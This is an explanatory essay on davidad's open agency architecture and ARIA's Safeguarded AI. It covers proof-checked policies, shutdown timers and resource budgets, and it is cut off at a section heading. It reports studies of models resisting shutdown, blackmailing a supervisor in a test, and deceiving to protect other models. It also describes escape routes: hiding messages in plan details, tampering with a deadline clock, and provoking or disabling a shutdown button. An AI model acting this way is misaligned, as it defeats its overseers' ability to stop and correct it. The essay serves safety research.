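# Time-limited, verified policies and resource budgets in the open agency architecture and Safeguarded AI

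## What are the open agency architecture and Safeguarded AI?

The open agency architecture is a design for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published it in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Under the design, an AI system may act in the world only after a small, trusted program has checked a mathematical proof that the system will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple later launched Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

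Developers mostly judge a model by evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to it, and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke its worst behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind the ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) points out that these tests can demonstrate a problem, but passing them gives little confidence about prompts nobody tried. Users also wrap models in software that calls them repeatedly, which multiplies the untested conditions. Dalrymple wants a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which requires a proof because no amount of sampling can cover them all. A proof can only be about something with a mathematical definition, so the method needs a mathematical description of the environment where the AI will work.

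### A running example: balancing a grid

An electricity grid stays up only while supply matches demand from moment to moment, and the match gets harder to keep as wind farms, rooftop solar and batteries join the network. Dalrymple lists this balancing job among the early candidates for Safeguarded AI. Suppose a grid operator wants to hand it to an AI. (The figures that follow are illustrative.)

The AI's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to do. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, defines it as a function that takes the history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action. On the grid, the observations include frequency, load, wind output and battery charge, and the actions are instructions to power stations and batteries. The policy will usually be a neural network, and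 nobody can tell what a large network will do in a strange situation by reading its weights.

The *world model* describes the grid. It consists of an observation function, which gives the sensor readings in each state, and a transition model, which gives the possible next states after the AI acts. Human experts have to audit the world model because every later proof depends on it being correct. It can be narrow, though, since balancing a grid requires modeling power lines and weather but not most of biology.

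A *trajectory* is one complete run through the model, the whole sequence of states and actions. A *specification* marks some trajectories as unsafe and caps their probability. The operator might require that, over the next 24 hours, the chance of a hospital losing power stays at or below 3 in 10,000, wherever in a plausible range C the day begins:

For every starting condition c in C, P(unsafe trajectory | policy, c) ≤ 0.0003

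Dalrymple's specifications can also count harm against the AI only if the victim would have avoided it had the AI done nothing. If the storm would have blacked out a hospital anyway, that blackout does not count against the AI.

A requirement like this has no meaning without the world model. A verifier could still prove facts about the network's inputs and outputs, for example that a tiny error in a sensor reading never flips an instruction. But whether the hospital loses power depends on cables and transformers outside the network.

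The remaining component is the *proof certificate*, a proof that a policy meets its specification, written in enough detail for a very simple program to check. Finding such a proof for a large neural network may take an enormous search, but a powerful, untrusted AI can do the searching because the program checks the result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) puts the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. If the AI makes a mistake or cheats, the certificate fails the check and the policy never leaves the computer that produced it. Trust in the policy therefore depends on the checker, the world model and the specification, and people have to get all three right.

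Dalrymple and colleagues turn this arrangement into a general definition. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee need not be a proof. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. At level 7, it runs a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but when the search stops, there is no measure of what it has missed. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The revised 2024 version of the ARIA thesis accepted levels 7 to 9, so "provably safe" fits the 2022 design better than everything the programme was willing to fund.

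### The design of December 2022

davidad keeps three jobs apart: describing the world and what people want from it, planning against that description, and acting in real time. He points to MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of its game, as a sign that the separation need not cost ability. He also concedes that nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable, and his own design depends on a readable one.

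Work begins with AI services called modellers. They draft formal descriptions from scientific data and human ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers act as adversaries, looking for trajectories that the current model allows but that an expert would find very surprising. In a model of a power grid, that might be a transformer that runs at double load for a week without overheating, which would suggest that the model leaves out heat.

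A parallel set of services, the elicitors, helps stakeholders write down what they want in the formal language of the model. Here too, some of them search for trajectories that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate, such as one where the grid never suffers a blackout because the AI has disconnected every factory. Version-control systems, like those that software teams use, record each edit, who approved it and where people have agreed to disagree.

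The next step is to search for a policy inside the world model using reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error against a numerical reward. A verified simulator supplies pessimistic runs, in which the uncertain parts of the model turn out badly for the current policy. The simulator finds these runs by branch and bound, a method that splits the possibilities into regions and discards any region that provably cannot contain the worst case. AI heuristics can speed up the splitting, and a bad heuristic only wastes time because it cannot cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

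Training produces several policies, each making different trade-offs between the stakeholders' wishes, and a model checker tries to prove bounds on their behavior. The checker works with the entire network, including the parts no human can interpret. Kolly and Segerie add ordinary scrutiny at this stage, such as red-teaming and interpretability work, partly because davidad expects at least one stakeholder to insist on it.

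A bargaining solver then calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and chooses one where no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. A valid certificate only makes a policy eligible for deployment. People receive reports on the proposed policy and on how the world is likely to develop without it, then decide by something like a weighted vote whether to deploy it.

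They deploy a *top-level policy*, which works at a high level of abstraction to keep the computation manageable. It delegates detailed work to *task policies*, each of which has a narrow job and runs only very briefly, and it specifies the reward used to train them. For the grid, the top-level policy might set how much reserve power each region should hold this evening, while a task policy manages the charging of one battery for a few minutes. A separate ensemble of estimators infers the state of the world from sensor data, which makes it harder for any one component to give the others false information. If the top-level policy malfunctions, people can delete it and return to the earlier steps.

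### Uncertainty without probabilities

Engineers will disagree about how the grid behaves, and part of its behaviour depends on what people choose to do. The usual Bayesian treatment assigns a probability to every possibility. davidad prefers *credal sets*, which are convex sets of probability distributions, meaning that each set contains every weighted average of its members. A guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

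Suppose a grid operator accepts at most a 3 in 10,000 probability that a policy leaves a hospital without power on a cold evening, and has two models of that evening. In the first, households use less power when the price rises, and a candidate policy has a risk of 1 in 10,000. In the second, households ignore the price, and the risk is 4 in 10,000. An analyst who thinks the models equally likely would average the risks to get 2.5 in 10,000 and approve the policy. The credal set contains both models and all their mixtures. If the first model has weight w, the risk is 4 − 3w in 10,000. The guarantee must hold for every w from 0 to 1, and the policy fails because its risk at w = 0 is above the limit. A rival policy with risks of 2 and 2.5 in 10,000 passes for every w, so the operator can approve it without deciding which model is right.

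In this example, checking the two extreme models is enough because the risk changes linearly between them. The check gets harder when the uncertainty applies separately at every step, as in davidad's transition model. The real system may then match one model at six o'clock and the other at seven, and such a combination can be riskier than either model alone.

Uncertainty to which no one assigns a probability is called *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour especially this way, since it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and accurate. They would instead list a class of things that people might do and require that the specification hold for each. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that this doesn't cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

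The set must be large enough to include the truth but small enough for a useful policy to pass verification. A commenter on davidad's post observed that striking this balance is much of the plan's work, and that if it can be done, there should be a toy example showing it. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed.

### Three hypotheses

The plan works only if several hypotheses stated by davidad are true. The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can train a predictive world model that a group of humans fully understands and that is accurate enough to end the "acute risk period". This period is roughly the years in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with AI and nobody could reliably prevent it. The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that there are features of trajectories that humans can understand, that it is feasible to keep all of them near zero, and that doing so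 makes existential safety highly probable. The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that it could become practical, soon enough to matter, to train policies whose behaviour a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence. He adds a time-bounded optimization thesis, about whether training with a deadline keeps capable agents from locking in their influence.

Opinions differ most sharply on the world model. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expects it to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer commenting on their post found that very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. To illustrate deontic sufficiency, davidad notes that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. The analogy holds up best where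 a crude measurement closely predicts the harm, as loudness does. On model checking, Kolly and Segerie describe fast progress in verifying neural networks, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but say that checks on reinforcement-learning agents still worked only in simple environments.

davidad also claims that if any of the hypotheses is false, people would find out before deployment, so that the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. For model checking this is clearly right, because without a certificate nothing gets deployed. It is less clear for scientific sufficiency. A world model that omits some way for the grid to fail will still yield valid certificates, and the modellers that search for surprising trajectories can only search among those the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by putting a number on the model's own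 unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps should meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 that comes to about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. The arithmetic is sound, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

### A stop-gap

davidad calls the system a stop-gap, meant to prevent catastrophe while people keep working on what an AI should ultimately value. Because human values are difficult to specify, he argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023) that the specification should instead describe the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water.

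This covers little of ethics, since davidad prefers to define harm as the violation of a boundary, such as the one between a person and their surroundings. Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that a system built on this idea could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics. It probably could not prevent deaths from cancer, which happens inside the boundary. In the comments on the 2022 post, davidad accepted that the plan would "route around the central problem" of alignment, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He thinks the long run will need something more ambitious, and he offers the architecture as a compromise because the world may not have time to wait for that.

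The system would need to be powerful even though its aims are modest, because ending the acute risk period would mean changing the world on a very large scale. A footnote to the 2022 post mentions an initial phase in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". In the August list, davidad accepts that ending the period requires dangerous capabilities, and proposes to contain them and limit their use.

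### The documents in order

davidad's post of December 2022 came first. Kolly and Segerie trace the name "open agency", and many of the high-level ideas, to Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler's own essay, *The Open Agency Model*, followed in February 2023. It contrasts a single agent that plans and acts on its own goals with an organisation in which some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out limited tasks. Formal proof plays no part in the essay, whereas davidad's design depends on proof and on a formal world model. Kolly and Segerie's explanation of April 2023 supplies many of the practical details, and the August 2023 list takes familiar problems of AI safety one at a time and gives the architecture's answer to each. These are informal proposals. davidad introduced the 2022 post as an early draft that was "probably worth the reader's time".

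ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's thesis in February 2024. A month later, he added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely superseded it, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. The thesis has a narrower target than the post. It describes a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI models help to write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a policy that is easy to verify. The goal is a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. The thesis also calls for finite-horizon guarantees, which cover a stated period, and for a more cautious backup policy that takes over when verification of the main one fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors, followed in May 2024.

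Dalrymple has since become technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The current thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, is dated May 2026 and is by the programme director, Nora Ammann. She shifts the programme towards tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as their first use. She keeps the specifications, the certificates and the comparison with a world in which the AI does nothing.

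### Two limits on a deployed policy

Two constraints on the deployed policy follow from this design. The first is that the policy runs only for a fixed period. The August 2023 list proposes a "shutdown timer" that lets people change course periodically, and Kolly and Segerie describe restarting everything if the outcome is disappointing. People must also verify the policy again before renewing it. This requirement is an inference from the rule that nothing runs without a certificate, since a certificate for 24 hours on the grid doesn't cover the 25th hour.

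The second is a *resource budget*, a cap on what the policy may consume or control while it runs. The term covers several limits that the sources name separately. Drexler writes of "time and budget constraints" on tasks. Kolly and Segerie list limits on the region of the world a policy works in, the level of abstraction of its role, the complexity of what it handles, its influence and its ambition. They would limit influence by requiring several policies to agree before anything happens, as with the triple redundancy of aircraft controls, and limit ambition by requiring the policy to respect the boundaries of whatever already exists. The August list adds a cap on the complexity of plans and a penalty for pushing the world away from the course it would otherwise have taken. A checker could read some of these quantities, such as the number of batteries a policy controls, directly from the world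 model. Other limits, such as respect for existing boundaries, need a formal definition before they can be checked.

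## What are the limits on a deployed policy meant to prevent?

A proof certificate covers only the harms written into the specification. A policy could pass the check and still leave people worse off, and davidad and his critics describe five ways. The policy could lock the world into a state that people can't reverse, or gather power because power helps with nearly any task. It could destroy something valuable while doing its task well. A mistake in the world model could go uncorrected for years. And a plan could contain a message that the people approving it don't notice.

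### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is a change, made by or through an AI system, that people cannot later reverse. Suppose the grid operator asks for as few blackouts as possible over fifty years. Every new factory adds to the risk of blackouts, so the policy signs fifty-year supply contracts with existing customers and refuses to connect anyone else. Blackouts stay within the limit and nobody gets hurt, but the people in the region can no longer choose a different economy.

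A commenter raised the general problem in an online discussion of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The commenter argued that a system that has to satisfy many different safety specifications at once may either do nothing or keep the world locked into some "least-harmful path". That path might not be pleasant, because safety specifications describe what people want to avoid and leave out most of what they want.

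davidad replied that doing nothing was the likelier failure. He thought the locked path was possible if the specification language ended up treating causality or decisions differently from how he hopes. His main defence is an objective that compares two sets of futures: those in which the AI acts to reach the goal, and those in which the goal happens to come about. On the grid, many futures with few blackouts also contain new factories. A policy that bans factories makes the future much narrower than the goal requires, and the objective penalises it for that. The commenter saw a drawback. People want many things that no specification mentions, and an objective that penalises extra certainty may make those less secure too.

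davidad then added that, "as a fail-safe", he would use time-bounded utility functions to mitigate the downsides of lock-in. A utility function is a numerical score for outcomes, and a time-bounded one ignores everything after a set date. In this role the time limit is a second line of defence, in case the comparison of futures turns out to be badly defined or badly built. A policy whose score stops on 31 December gains nothing from controlling the grid on 1 January. Any lock-in that takes continual effort, such as turning away new customers every week, should therefore lapse. The fifty-year contracts would remain in force, and a demolished power station would stay demolished. So the time limit is a fail-safe against a policy that wants to keep control, and it does much less about changes that last by themselves.

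The commenter also asked whether a time-bounded utility function gives up any guarantee about what happens after the deadline. It does, unless the specification adds conditions on the final state. For example, a policy scored only through December could leave every battery empty at the start of January.

In the 2022 post, davidad suggests that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for some number of decades, weighing the harm that certain kinds of lock-in could do in that time against how long a more ambitious solution to alignment might take. If the policy expires only after decades, the time limit protects later generations more than the people who live under the policy.

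### Power as a means to almost any goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many different agents are likely to pursue them. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI given the job of proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet, including its people, into computers to work on it.

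A modest goal doesn't remove the incentive to gain power. *A list of core AI safety problems* points out that in an uncertain world, an agent can always make success a little more likely by gaining power, even if success is a simple yes or no. For example, a grid policy that is 98% likely to avoid a blackout could reach 99% by taking over the gas network. The list therefore suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that the policy scores no higher for reaching 99%.

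The best-known mathematical treatment is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future counts. They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

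POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best total discounted reward available from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

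Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown depends on symmetry. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "switched off", and cares only about its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Switched off" gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand states, being switched off is best in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers environments with randomness, and conclude that optimal policies of this kind tend to avoid shutdown in many situations.

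The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to trained policies but do not prove it. They also count every shuffle equally, although they acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. The shutdown result applies to agents that care about the distant future. If the discount factor γ is 0 and the rewards are independent random numbers, an agent choosing between two paths is equally likely to prefer either, however many options lie further along. This is one reason to expect a shutdown timer to help.

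An optimal agent doesn't always choose the state with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because going to the higher-power state would usually be a detour.

Philosophers have criticised the step from such results to predictions about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that these could outweigh its interest in survival. He also examines a later proof about trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the training situations. Thorstad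 finds this implausible, since an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper on language models, notes the further objection that agents with different goals may choose different intermediate steps. It concludes that the critiques do not remove the safety concern but change what the evidence has to show.

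These objections are weaker against the policies davidad wants to deploy than against today's chatbots, because his architecture trains a policy to score well on a stated objective, which is closer to what Turner and colleagues assume. The specification and the limits also have to restrain the policy without relying on it to respect human preferences, since according to the August 2023 list, the plan can work without AI systems ever valuing humans as ends in themselves.

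### Damage along the way

A policy can also do what people asked and ruin something they forgot to mention. An *irreversible side effect* is a lasting change that the task did not call for. One task davidad suggests specifying is having a fleet of robots install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. If the specification covers only the number of panels, the robots may go through a nesting site because that is the fastest route.

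A policy can cause this kind of damage without seeking power, because it only has to be indifferent to what it damages. Turner and colleagues observe that for most reward functions, an optimal agent would not immediately break a vase, because breaking it leaves the agent with fewer options. But a robot whose only job is to cross the room quickly gains nothing from keeping the vase intact, so it may break the vase if it is in the way.

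The August 2023 list has two remedies. The first is that the specification should cover whole trajectories, because one that covers only the final state allows any means of reaching it. The second is the penalty for divergence from the do-nothing baseline, which is the course the world would take without the AI. Neither remedy can forbid every lasting change, because some jobs require them. Fixing a panel to a roof, for example, means drilling into it, so somebody has to decide which lasting changes are part of the job.

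### Mistakes that nobody revisits

Every certificate inherits the errors in its world model and specification. Suppose the engineers list hospitals as places that must keep their power but forget patients who use breathing machines at home. During a shortage, the policy cuts power to residential streets first, and its certificate is still valid.

The developers can catch some omissions in advance. Under the August 2023 list, they would show people the simulated consequences of a plan and use their reactions to find safety properties missing from the specification. People will still miss some, and a correct model can become wrong later, for instance when thousands of households switch to electric heating.

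Such an error does more damage the longer the policy runs. The shutdown timer gives people a chance to step in, but according to the list, only if the specification is good enough to keep most of them physically and mentally intact until then. Re-verifying the policy against an updated model gives them another chance. Neither measure detects the error itself, so if nobody has told the engineers about the breathing machines, they can renew the same policy with the same omission and a new certificate.

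### Messages in the details of a plan

In davidad's design, the most capable AI works inside an isolated computing environment, and only its plans and policies come out. He recognises that a malicious system could use the plans to escape, by hiding harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then correctly proving that the design meets the specification. Hiding messages in this way is called *steganography*.

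An AI system can hide a message in its plan whenever more than one plan would work. If 1,024 layouts of a substation are equally good, choosing one can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A design with hundreds of such choices could hold several sentences, perhaps addressed to an employee who might help the system escape. The cap on plan complexity in the August 2023 list leaves less room for hidden messages.

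A plan could also influence people without any code. A commenter on the list worried about AI-generated persuasion that leaves people "effectively insane", and doubted that anyone could specify this harm formally. davidad answered that the system in the box may argue only that its plan meets the specification. People decide what they value earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. The world model also includes little about how people respond to what they hear, which should steer the search away from plans that work by propaganda. He conceded that someone could deliberately remove this protection by adding a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language.

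In the discussion of the position paper, davidad expected a penalty on complexity to reduce the risk of hidden messages to an acceptable level, and said he would like to fund an experiment on it. The commenter who had raised lock-in wasn't persuaded, because a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which makes a plan simpler. The commenter added that an experiment could show only that nobody had yet found a way in which the system was unsafe, which is not a guarantee. The objection seems right, since a limit on complexity restricts how much information a plan can contain but doesn't prevent a short plan from being misleading.

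### Do current AI systems behave this way?

Accidental damage and outdated models are risks with any machine. Power-seeking is more contentious because it requires a tendency that ordinary machines lack. Researchers have been testing language models for early signs of it.

The most prominent test is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad summarises. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

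Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. With no advance warning, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It complied in 84% when the instructions warned it and told it to comply. Compliance rose to 100% when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to allow it, and stayed there when the researchers told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

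The researchers concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. They saw a risk of accidents but no strong evidence of a drive to survive. The models' written reasoning also often suggested that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. A commenter replied that this was still instrumental convergence, because the models had inferred that shutdown would prevent them from finishing their task. The commenter added that developers cannot write a special instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. One of the researchers distinguished protecting the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and thought that protecting the task explained everything they had seen.

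The narrower tendency is already a problem for a time-limited policy, because an operator needs the policy to stop on time whether it resists out of self-preservation or diligence. But in Google DeepMind's control experiment, where the shutdown request arrived after the model had finished its task, all three models complied every time. A policy whose objective ends on its shutdown date should be in a similar position, if training actually gives it that objective.

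Developers have found more alarming behaviour in their own tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanied Claude 4. The model read fictional emails indicating that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A follow-up with 16 models also found self-preserving behaviour. But Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that the scenario made the harmful action the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports research in which models used deception to stop other models from being shut down. If that result holds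 up, it matters for an architecture that runs many short-lived policies at once.

Other studies have tested whether agents exceed their authority during routine work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) had seven models administer a simulated computer system over 2,800 tasks. The estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model, and the study found more pronounced problems with models gaming their instructions and resisting changes to their goals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran ten models through 1,680 trials in which breaking an instruction would help with the task. Violations were rare but occurred in most models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%.

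Azarm and Wei call the power-seeking they found minimal, which is fair for a closely supervised chatbot. But at the highest rate they report, an agent handling twenty such tasks a day would overstep about once a day, which is far too often for a power grid.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of the traits that could lead to a loss of control and judged the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their verdict on self-preservation rests on two studies that put models in artificial crises. Neither tested whether models quietly gather resources or take precautions against shutdown long in advance, which is the behaviour a resource budget is meant to prevent. The review also covers only models available by mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

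Thorstad argues that such findings are far from showing that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He is right, but much weaker evidence is enough to justify limits. Models have already put their task ahead of a stop instruction when nobody had specified which took priority, and that is reason enough to build the stop into the design. The table pairs each failure with the limit meant to address it.

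| Failure | Example | Limit meant to answer it | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | A grid policy refuses all new customers | An objective and a deployment that end on a fixed date | Changes that last without further effort |
| Power-seeking | The policy takes over the gas network to gain one more point of reliability | A resource budget and a capped score, with a shutdown timer that leaves less time for power to pay off | Forms of influence that the budget does not measure |
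| Irreversible side effects | Robots build solar panels over a nesting site | A penalty for divergence from the do-nothing baseline | Harm that the chosen measure of divergence leaves out |
| Uncorrected errors | The specification omits patients who use breathing machines at home | Expiry, followed by re-verification against an updated model and specification | Errors that nobody has noticed by the renewal date |
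| Hidden messages or influence | A substation design contains a message to an employee | A cap on the complexity of plans | Short messages, and manipulation by omission |

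## Does a time limit remove the reason to resist shutdown?

A policy with a deadline gains nothing by running past it, but it may still gain by resisting an earlier shutdown. The idea of a deadline came out of the older, harder problem of building an agent that lets people switch it off at any time.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function scores ordinary work and another rewards stopping. The problem is to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions: it stops when somebody presses the button, it doesn't prevent the press, it doesn't cause the press, it builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise it does its ordinary work as well as it can.

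The obvious way to combine the two scores is to use the ordinary score if nobody presses the button and the shutdown score if somebody does. Suppose a policy expects 10 points from ordinary work and 4 points for stopping on command, and the operator is 50% likely to press. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average. If the policy can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it will, because it then gets 9. If the designers raise the reward for stopping to 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 points on average, but provoking the operator into pressing it is worth 16. A grid policy could do that by causing a blackout. Soares and colleagues prove in their model that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if the reward for stopping is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high.

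They then examine *utility indifference*, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives compensating utility, calculated so that it expects the same total either way. The agent then has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but it also has no incentive to keep the button effective. If it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown command takes any extra effort, it leaves that part out.

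The agent can also profit from its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points, and the designers' formula bases the compensation for a press on that case. The agent would expect 10 points whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues found no combination that met all five conditions and left the problem open.

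### From a button to a timer

In December 2022, davidad proposed to avoid this problem by fixing the shutdown time in advance. The objective changes at time T whatever the agent does, so the agent has no human decision to influence. He presents this as an answer to an easier question, because people can no longer choose when to shut the agent down.

davidad didn't claim the idea was new, and a commenter pointed to a 2017 paper that joins objectives in a similar way. davidad replied that, until its objective switches, the agent in that paper must act exactly as if it were going to run forever, which includes gathering power for the long term. His timer is meant to produce an agent that acts as though its time is short.

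The *time-bounded optimization thesis*, as Kolly and Segerie put it, is that researchers can find reward functions and training techniques that encourage an AI system to optimise only within a time limit. They add that this gets around the problem of *corrigibility*, which is how to make an AI system accept correction, "quite simply". davidad can write down a suitable reward function and prove something about it, but nobody can yet prove that training will produce a network that follows it.

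### The mathematics of a deadline

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent runs forever and that future rewards lose value at a constant rate. Let Q(s, a) be the total value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The infinite-horizon Bellman equation defines it in terms of the next step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

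R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and γ is the discount rate. The same Q applies on every day of the agent's life, because an endless future always lies ahead. In the finite-horizon equation, the time t becomes an input:

Q(t, s, a) = R(t, s, a) + average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q(t + 1, s′, a′)]

Q is zero after the last step. The equation needs no discount rate because it sums a finite number of rewards, and an algorithm can solve it by working backwards from the last step.

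A time limit reduces how much the agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose a grid policy scores up to 1 point an hour. (The figures here and below are illustrative.) With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 an hour, an endless future is worth up to 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 points. Removing a 1% risk of permanent shutdown is worth up to 10 points, or ten hours of perfect work. If the policy runs for only 24 hours, removing the same risk is worth at most 0.24 points.

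A finite horizon alone leaves the agent indifferent to everything after the deadline, including whether it is still running. davidad therefore adds one more step, at which the agent gets zero if it has shut down and a heavy penalty if it has not. If each of the T steps before this pays between r_min and r_max, the penalty is

C × T × (r_max − r_min)

where C is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose. The rest of the expression is the largest difference that the agent's behaviour could make to its score during the task. It follows that an optimal agent accepts at most a 1/C chance of missing the deadline, provided that some available policy shuts down with certainty.

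For the 24-hour grid policy, C = 1,000 gives a penalty of 24,000 points. A policy with a 1 in 500 chance of still running at the deadline would lose 48 points on average, twice the maximum reward for the whole day. Working backwards from the deadline shows that the policy does what the operator wants. It shuts down at the final moment because the reward for a little more work can't make up for the penalty. An hour earlier, it keeps working because it can finish the hour's work and still shut down in time.

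The guarantee covers only late shutdown, so the policy may still stop too early. If a storm makes every available action score worse than stopping, the policy will stop during the storm. To prevent this, the designers have to score the hours after an early stop so that stopping early doesn't improve the score.

### Why the agent leaves its clock alone

An optimal agent with a deadline has a reason to protect its clock, because it plans ahead and judges any change to the clock by its present objective. If it set the clock back by twelve hours, it would still be running at the real deadline and would receive the penalty.

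A time limit can remove the reason to resist shutdown only if the agent's objective refers to the actual time and not to the reading on the clock. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposes AI systems that want to shut down, describes a similar confusion. An AI trained to press a shutdown button may learn to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down. It then has a reason to disconnect the button so that it can press it and keep running. A policy that always receives its penalty when the clock reads 24:00 could likewise learn to avoid that reading, most simply by stopping the clock. To prevent this, training would have to include runs in which the clock is wrong and the penalty follows the real time.

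An agent may also be unsure of the time. A commenter worried that it would then keep working in case its clock was fast, and Goldstein and Robinson raise a similar doubt about goals with a date attached. davidad's penalty has the opposite effect. In the last hour, the grid policy can earn at most 1 more point, so it should stop as soon as it estimates more than a 1 in 24,000 chance of running past the deadline. An unreliable clock therefore makes the policy stop early, which protects people from a policy that runs too long but may leave the grid without a controller.

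### How short does the limit have to be?

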